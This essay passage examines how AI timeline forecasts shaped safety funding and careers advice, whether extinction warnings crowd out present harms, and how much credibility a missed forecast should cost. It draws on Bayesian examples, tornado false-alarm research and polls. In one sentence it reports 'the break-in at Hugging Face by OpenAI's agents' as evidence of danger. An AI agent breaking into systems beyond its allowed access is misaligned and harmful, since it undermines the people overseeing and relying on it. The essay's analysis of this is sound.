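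Spending on AI safety grew before any survey found AI researchers expecting AI sooner. It nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, which CEA attributed to MIRI, AI companies and the Future of Life Institute's grants. The researchers' median date moved sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when the safety field was already growing. Funders and their advisers often expected AI much earlier than the surveyed researchers did, and their forecasts may have mattered instead.

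Coefficient Giving's account of its recent growth suggests that technical progress shortened timelines, which sped up grants. The head of its AI safety grantmaking gave shorter timelines as the first reason for urgency. That person's own timelines had shifted "largely in response to rapid progress in capabilities", the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue, and daily use of AI.

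Some of the resulting decisions clearly depend on when transformative AI is forecast to arrive. In 2025, the funder set up a team to plan for it arriving within a few years. It has also shortened its investigations, and it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

But Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026, while its AI safety grants grew about sixfold. The two causes are connected, because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but the similar growth suggests that the funder was also expanding for more general reasons. It thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

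### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, is a well-documented example of an organisation that changed its work because of a forecast. It announced the change in March 2025 in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Because of the speed of recent progress and the resources going into AI, it thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also believed there was limited time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms.

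To make the change, the organisation planned to publish hardly anything new on subjects that didn't help AGI go well, and to do little or no research on careers in other areas. It would also set a higher standard for advertising other jobs and do less to build the effective altruism movement. It acknowledged that this would leave these areas more neglected, and that it was "taking a bet". It kept its existing articles and general career guide, and would still cover subjects such as biosecurity where they overlapped with AI.

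80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk first since 2016, so the forecast did not make AI its top concern. Many of its staff already saw AI risk as their main priority, and one wrote that the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year. The nearer date better explains why the organisation stopped dividing its effort among several causes.

When 80,000 Hours posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who worked on AI full-time objected that, although timelines had shortened, the case for AGI being an existential risk had not obviously become stronger. The same reader cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

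Student organisers at the University of Chicago had been sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for individual career advice. One organiser expected to stop, because the group had recommended 80,000 Hours for advice on all kinds of careers. Others replied that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about which careers people should pursue, students were better off knowing.

Several readers wanted a separate organisation for AI careers, so the original could continue. One argued that even if transformative AI were five years away, the world would still need specialists to prevent nuclear war and pandemics in the meantime. Staff agreed that this work mattered. But they had limited time to write, and building an audience for a new website would take years they couldn't spare if their forecast was right.

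Another reader asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to broadening its work again if AI investment or test scores fell short of a stated level by 2030. The organisation had said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, and that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course. Without such a commitment, an organisation can change its priorities because of a forecast without having to reconsider them if the forecast proves wrong.

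### Promises that pay for themselves

The sociology of expectations, a branch of the study of science and technology, examines how promises help create the resources needed to fulfil them. A company promises a result, and investors who believe it provide money and staff. Competitors invest too, because they fear being left behind. The promise becomes a target that engineers must meet, and all this effort makes the result more likely. OpenAI's deadline for an automated research intern worked partly this way.

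If people believe that AGI will arrive by 2030 and invest accordingly, AGI by 2030 becomes more likely. A warning should have the opposite effect. If people believe that AI will escape control by 2030 and spend money on preventing it, the disaster should become less likely. But the warning can create a group of people and institutions to deal with the danger.

For decades, warnings about AI led to very little action. Acting on even a bold forecast requires a funder who believes it, and Donald Michie never found one for the study he proposed in the 1970s.

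The theory fits the 2020s better. Coefficient Giving decided to spend more in 2026 partly because it expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations large enough to use their money well. The forecast of new donations was therefore already increasing funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. According to the post, the main shortage is of people who can find projects worth funding, though Coefficient Giving has an obvious reason to stress that shortage in a job advertisement.

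Some of the new money also depends on optimism about AI. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give about $250 million to safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. If investors believe the company's promises, the stake becomes more valuable and the foundation can afford more safety work, even if those investors never think about loss of control.

The number of funders also makes support look broader than it is. Dustin Moskovitz supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder. A few wealthy people who accept a forecast can make a field grow, whatever most researchers think.

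### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

80,000 Hours openly shifted effort from other causes to AI. Many AI ethics researchers believe that public debate has made a similar but unacknowledged choice, by focusing on distant or extreme dangers instead of the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an article titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

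*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. The argument mainly concerns what governments and institutions choose to work on, so it could be true even if public concern about those harms had not fallen.

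Gary Marcus blames people who predict that AGI is close for the lack of attention to cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography made without people's consent, writing that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention". He also thinks exaggerated claims helped persuade the American government that language models were vital to national survival, and that this encouraged it to use unreliable systems in war.

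Cybercrime doesn't fit his argument well, because the AI companies that warned most loudly about superintelligence also made hacking one of the main dangers in their safety frameworks. Work on an extreme danger can therefore help with a present one. His argument is more plausible for bias and fake pornography, which those frameworks did not prioritise.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

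The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. All the groups were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger must mean worrying less about another. But participants read a few headlines rather than following years of news coverage, and they did not have to choose which problem a newspaper should cover or a legislature should debate. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

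Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise people, so they were looking for persuasive messages and did not test whether one worry displaces another.

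However, people can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, while grant budgets and staff have to be divided. A regulator that assigns ten of its 20 staff to catastrophic risks has only ten left for everything else. If the same warnings persuade the government to double the regulator's staff, it can assign 20 people to each. Crowding out therefore depends on whether warnings increase total resources or only redirect existing ones.

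The evidence on budgets is poor. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a compilation of grants connected with effective altruism, at first suggested that funding for AI and other long-term causes was displacing funding for global health. Its author withdrew some of the original conclusions after adding missing grants. The fuller data showed that the global health funder GiveWell had maintained its giving, though it had not kept pace with the growth in total funding. By one reader's calculation from the original data, funding fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health and by 13% for long-term causes, including AI. A simple shift of money to AI would not produce both declines.

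These figures compare AI safety with charities for the world's poorest people, not with research on biased or abusive AI. CEA's series doesn't allow that comparison either, because it excluded near-term policy from the start. OpenAI did drop persuasion, a present harm, from its safety framework, but there is no sign that it did so because of a forecast about superintelligence.

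## Does a missed forecast discredit the warning that came with it?

When a predicted date passes without the event, listeners have good reason to trust the forecaster less. How much less depends mainly on how confident the forecast was. The warning should lose credibility only if it has something in common with the predicted date, such as the same reasoning. Most of the evidence on how people actually react comes from tornado warnings.

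### How far belief should fall

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is right about AI progress being fast. If progress is slow instead, the predicted AI has only a 1% chance of arriving by the forecaster's deadline.

If the deadline passes without the AI arriving, she can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. She can imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 500 with fast progress and 500 with slow progress. If the chance of arrival by the deadline is 20% with fast progress and 1% with slow progress, the AI arrives on time in 100 of the fast worlds and 5 of the slow ones. A miss rules those worlds out, leaving 400 fast worlds and 495 slow ones. Her belief in fast progress should therefore fall from 50% to 400 out of 895, or about 45%.

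If the fast picture had given a 90% chance, only 50 fast worlds would remain, and her belief should fall to 50 out of 545, or about 9%.

People can lose too much trust in a forecaster if they mistake his most likely year for a confident prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for expert-level AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. If 2028 passes without it, a listener who was 50% confident in his judgment should still be about 42% confident. If she had taken "2028" as a 90% forecast, she would drop to 9% and blame him for confidence he never expressed. Geoffrey Hinton called his radiology forecast "completely obvious", so he deserved to lose much more trust when it failed.

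Cautious forecasters can also lose a lot of credit if they keep missing. A listener might start out 50% confident that AI progress is fast, and think each deadline has a 20% chance of being met if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. After five missed deadlines in a row, that confidence should fall to about 26%.

### When the danger claim should lose credit too

A warning should lose credibility if it relies on the reasoning that produced the missed date. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, implies both that superintelligence will arrive early and that people will have little time to correct the system's mistakes. If a date passes because improving AI turned out to be harder than expected, both conclusions become less likely. Norbert Wiener warned that an automated bottle factory programmed to maximize output could bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he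 could sell. That could happen however slowly AI advanced, so a missed date hardly affects his warning.

Whether a missed forecast discredits a warning depends partly on why the forecast missed. Hinton's forecast about radiology missed its date largely because of how hospitals work, so it gives little reason to doubt his warning about loss of control.

The loss should also spread if the listener was relying on the forecaster's judgement. Suppose she cannot assess the argument about danger herself, and treats the forecast of fast progress as a test of whether the forecaster's judgement is good. She would give the danger a 40% chance of being real if it is good and 5% if it is not. She starts with 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%, or 22.5%. The effect of a miss then depends on how confident the forecast was:

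| Chance the forecaster gave of arrival by the deadline | Her belief in fast progress after a miss | Her belief in the danger after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 21% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% | 8% |

Ben Garfinkel's case against deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky applies to people who believe a warning because they trust the person giving it. People who have worked through the argument themselves, or who have other evidence of the danger, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, have much less reason to change their minds after a missed forecast.

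### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are useful for studying the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore a warning because earlier ones were false. Researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

The most worrying results come from Simmons and Sutter (2009), who examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Deaths are better evidence than what people say they would do, but the figures do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

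In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. In the researchers' statistical model, a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. They urged significant caution about this result, partly because many earlier studies had found no such effect.

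Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people ignore weather warnings. They surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers with local weather records. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people had protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, and 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings. After a false alarm, they mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than before. However, participants reported their own behaviour, and people may overstate how sensibly they react.

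Both groups found that people have little idea how often warnings fail. Lim and colleagues' participants guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the true average in their counties was almost 90%. People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% described it as an event that did not happen as predicted, while 35% described it as a warning given without good reason. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it does not happen, the forecast is a false alarm in the first sense but not necessarily in the second.

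People's beliefs about a forecaster's accuracy may matter more than its actual record. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) report a large regional survey in which people who thought the National Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less. People who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Their beliefs about accuracy came only partly from experience.

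*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that avoids some of these problems by controlling the number of false alarms. Students decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads, with advice from a computer. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were unnecessary. More false alarms modestly reduced average trust, from 2.76 on a six-point scale with the fewest to 2.33 with the most.

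Reducing the false alarms also meant missing more freezes. The most cautious version of the computer recommended salt before all 18 freezing nights, while the version with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of them. Students trusted that version most, but its advice had no more influence on their decisions than having no advice.

The cry-wolf effect could be larger for AI warnings than for tornado warnings, because a missed AI forecast can make people doubt that the danger exists at all, while a false tornado alarm casts doubt only on the warning. The effect could also be smaller, because most people lose nothing when an AI forecast fails, whereas a false siren can make a whole town flee. In Carnation, Washington, where a dam's alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

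Campaigns against nuclear war and climate change are closer to the AI case, because they also concern disputed forecasts of very large disasters. Activists in both have warned of catastrophe for decades, and many governments still take them seriously although the worst has not happened. This suggests that a movement can survive missed deadlines, but it does not show how much trust the movement loses. Climate campaigners can also point to temperatures that are already rising.

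### AI dates and public concern

No known experiment has measured how much people trust the forecaster or fear the danger after learning of a missed AI forecast. The closest known one used forecasts whose dates had not yet passed. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in a wide range of professions, by 2026 in one group, 2030 in another and 2060 in the third. The fourth group read no date.

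According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that date may have seemed more credible than the earlier dates. None of the dates made much difference to support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies.

So anyone who names an early date to create urgency risks a visible failure within a few years and might raise little public concern. But Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found each date, so their explanation is a guess. Their experiment was also about jobs, and people might react differently to a date for losing control of AI.

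*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. The survey measured how arguments about extinction changed people's views, but did not test the effect of a missed forecast.

Researchers could run a simple experiment to test whether a missed forecast discredits a warning. They would tell one group that a forecaster had given a 90% chance of human-level AI by a date that has passed, and tell another group that the forecaster had given 20%. Both groups would then read the same argument about danger. If people followed Bayes' rule, the first group would trust the forecaster much less than the second would. The researchers could also have a different person make the argument, to find out whether the loss of trust spreads to people who never gave a date.

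### How many false alarms is a warning worth?

People who discount AI warnings have some reason to do so. Prominent researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and because nobody has time to examine every warning from scratch, a poor record is a quick and often useful guide. At a conference in late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

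A forecasting record has to consist of predictions that someone actually made. A call to regulate a model is not a prediction that the model will cause a disaster. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, mainly because it feared people would use the model to spread misinformation. Critics still cite the delay as a failed warning of catastrophe.

The record of extinction warnings is also one-sided, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Every such warning in the history books is therefore a false alarm, however great the danger was. Predictions about what AI will be able to do don't have this problem, so people can fairly judge forecasters on them. Correcting for forecasters' past errors no longer always means expecting later dates, since most recent forecasts had AI progressing more slowly than it did. Sceptics have also been wrong, as Gary Marcus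 was about AI and mathematics.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, argues in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that a good lookout should expect to raise many false alarms. A lookout who waits to be certain there is a wolf will often warn people too late. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering a false alarm, the lookout should warn people whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, even if that means up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf.

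A reader replied that the neighbours who have to come running may weigh a lost flock against a wasted trip differently from the person calling them. If a lost flock is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should come only when the chance is above 10%. A warning of a 5% chance would then be worth giving even though the neighbours should ignore it, and after enough such warnings nobody would come at all. Governments and AI companies are in a similar position. They would bear the burden of a pause in AI development, and many of them care less about a small chance of extinction than the people who want the pause do.

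The simplest answer is for forecasters to state the probability of a disaster and let their audience decide what to do. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises listeners not to dismiss someone because an unlikely disaster they warned about didn't happen, and to ask whether the chance is high enough to justify precautions.

Someone who gives a 5% chance to one disaster after another could avoid blame indefinitely, because they will usually be able to say that nothing has refuted the forecast. If the warnings are independent and 5% is right every time, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten predicted disasters will happen. It would take 59 such warnings to bring that chance below 5%. There are far fewer warnings about AI than this, and they are not independent, so a listener cannot judge a 5% warning by waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

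Grace proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, while one who gave it 20% gets 0.04. Forecasters can include smaller predictions that can be checked sooner, such as test scores and company revenue, as Kokotajlo's group did in *AI 2027*.

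A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. When computers kept working on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the fuss had been silly. If AI companies slow down because of a warning and nothing goes wrong, forecasters will have the same trouble proving that they helped.

Fear of blame may already keep some people quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about large but unlikely risks because others might call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. Many said they would give up a quarter of a month's salary to issue the warning anonymously. If forecasters react the same way, a harsher response to failed warnings would reduce exaggeration but also deter some warnings worth hearing.

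### Allies who never gave a date

Helen Toner feared in 2025 that forecasts naming an early year would also discredit people who had never made them. The public often sees everyone who worries about AI as one group. Each forecaster therefore has too little reason to be careful, because one who makes such a forecast can get most of the attention while colleagues share the blame if it is wrong.

Someone who said only that AI might be dangerous within 30 years does not deserve blame for a colleague's missed forecast. Stuart Russell, who says his case does not depend on imminence, has missed no deadline. But listeners have some reason to hold a forecaster's allies responsible if those allies used the early date to raise money or recruit staff, or if they got their own views from the same few people. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than it looks, and one person's failed forecast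 should reduce confidence in the others.

People who share a forecaster's concern but doubt the predicted date can protect their own credibility by disagreeing publicly before that date arrives. If they wait until afterwards, listeners cannot tell whether they ever doubted it.

### Stating the odds

Weather research supports including probabilities in warnings. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, adding the chance of a freeze to the computer's advice raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and made students more likely to follow the advice. Making the computer slightly less ready to recommend salting roads had no significant effect on either. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people trusted tornado warnings more and understood the risk better when the warnings included probabilities.

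Probabilities also helped when the forecasts were poor. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, the researchers doubled the average forecast error. On nights when salting was worth the cost, students who saw only a predicted temperature salted less often with the larger errors (58% of the time instead of 63%), while those who also saw the chance of a freeze salted more often (72% instead of 64%).

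In the same experiment, salting was still the better choice when the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, but students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. A low probability can reassure people even when they should act. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% therefore also needs to explain why that is high enough to act on.

Some people who think disaster is likely argue that hedged warnings will not produce urgent political action, and they accept the risk to their reputations. This is consistent if they really think disaster is that likely, but someone who privately puts the chance at 20% and implies 90% in public will lose far more trust if the forecast fails.

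Forecasters should also state their conditions precisely. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if companies do not deliberately slow down, so the group would need to specify in advance how much of a slowdown counts.

If a forecast fails, openness may limit the damage. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency from the agencies responsible can reduce scepticism and improve trust in the message and its source. Hinton set a poor example by giving several explanations of his radiology forecast, while Kokotajlo's group did better by publishing its errors and the reasons for each change of date.

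### Who stopped listening

Someone who never took a warning seriously cannot stop listening to it. That rules out many of the apparent examples in the history of AI:

| Forecast | Who turned away | Had they listened before? | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines within a generation (1960s) | The British council that funded research | Yes, as funders of AI, but not on safety | About a decade |
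| The same forecasts | AI researchers, who largely stopped discussing human-level AI | Partly: many thought takeover a real risk | About 30 years |
| Yudkowsky's Singularity dates (1999–2002) | Some people in AI safety, who argued in 2022 for deferring to him less | Yes | Unclear |
| Hinton on radiology (2016) | No clear example in government | Politicians sought his advice only later | — |
| *AI 2027* (2025), before its deadline | President Trump's advisers | No sign that they had | They kept rejecting it |

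The 1970s provide the clearest example of lasting damage. Researchers' long silence about human-level machines probably harmed safety more than the British cuts, which reduced funding for building AI. Failed forecasts were only one reason for that silence, though.

Funders sometimes supported forecasters whose predictions had failed. Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute a large grant in 2017, even though the institute had missed its target dates for building superhuman AI.

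Trump's advisers used the disappointment with GPT-5 to support a position they already held. But nine months later, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed White House officials. Those officials gave more weight to evidence of what AI could do than to anyone's record of predicting when it would do it.

The American public did not obviously turn away either. In a Future of Life Institute poll (2025), published two months after GPT-5's release, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed that June preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to a ban or no rules. Both organisations want stronger safeguards and chose their own questions. But ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports similar results from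 an academic survey of 1,330 adults, in which two in three thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, with little difference between the parties.

People can support AI regulation because they worry about jobs, scams or electricity bills and still distrust anyone who predicts superintelligence. A pollster could measure that distrust by asking the same people about named forecasters before and after the end of 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*.
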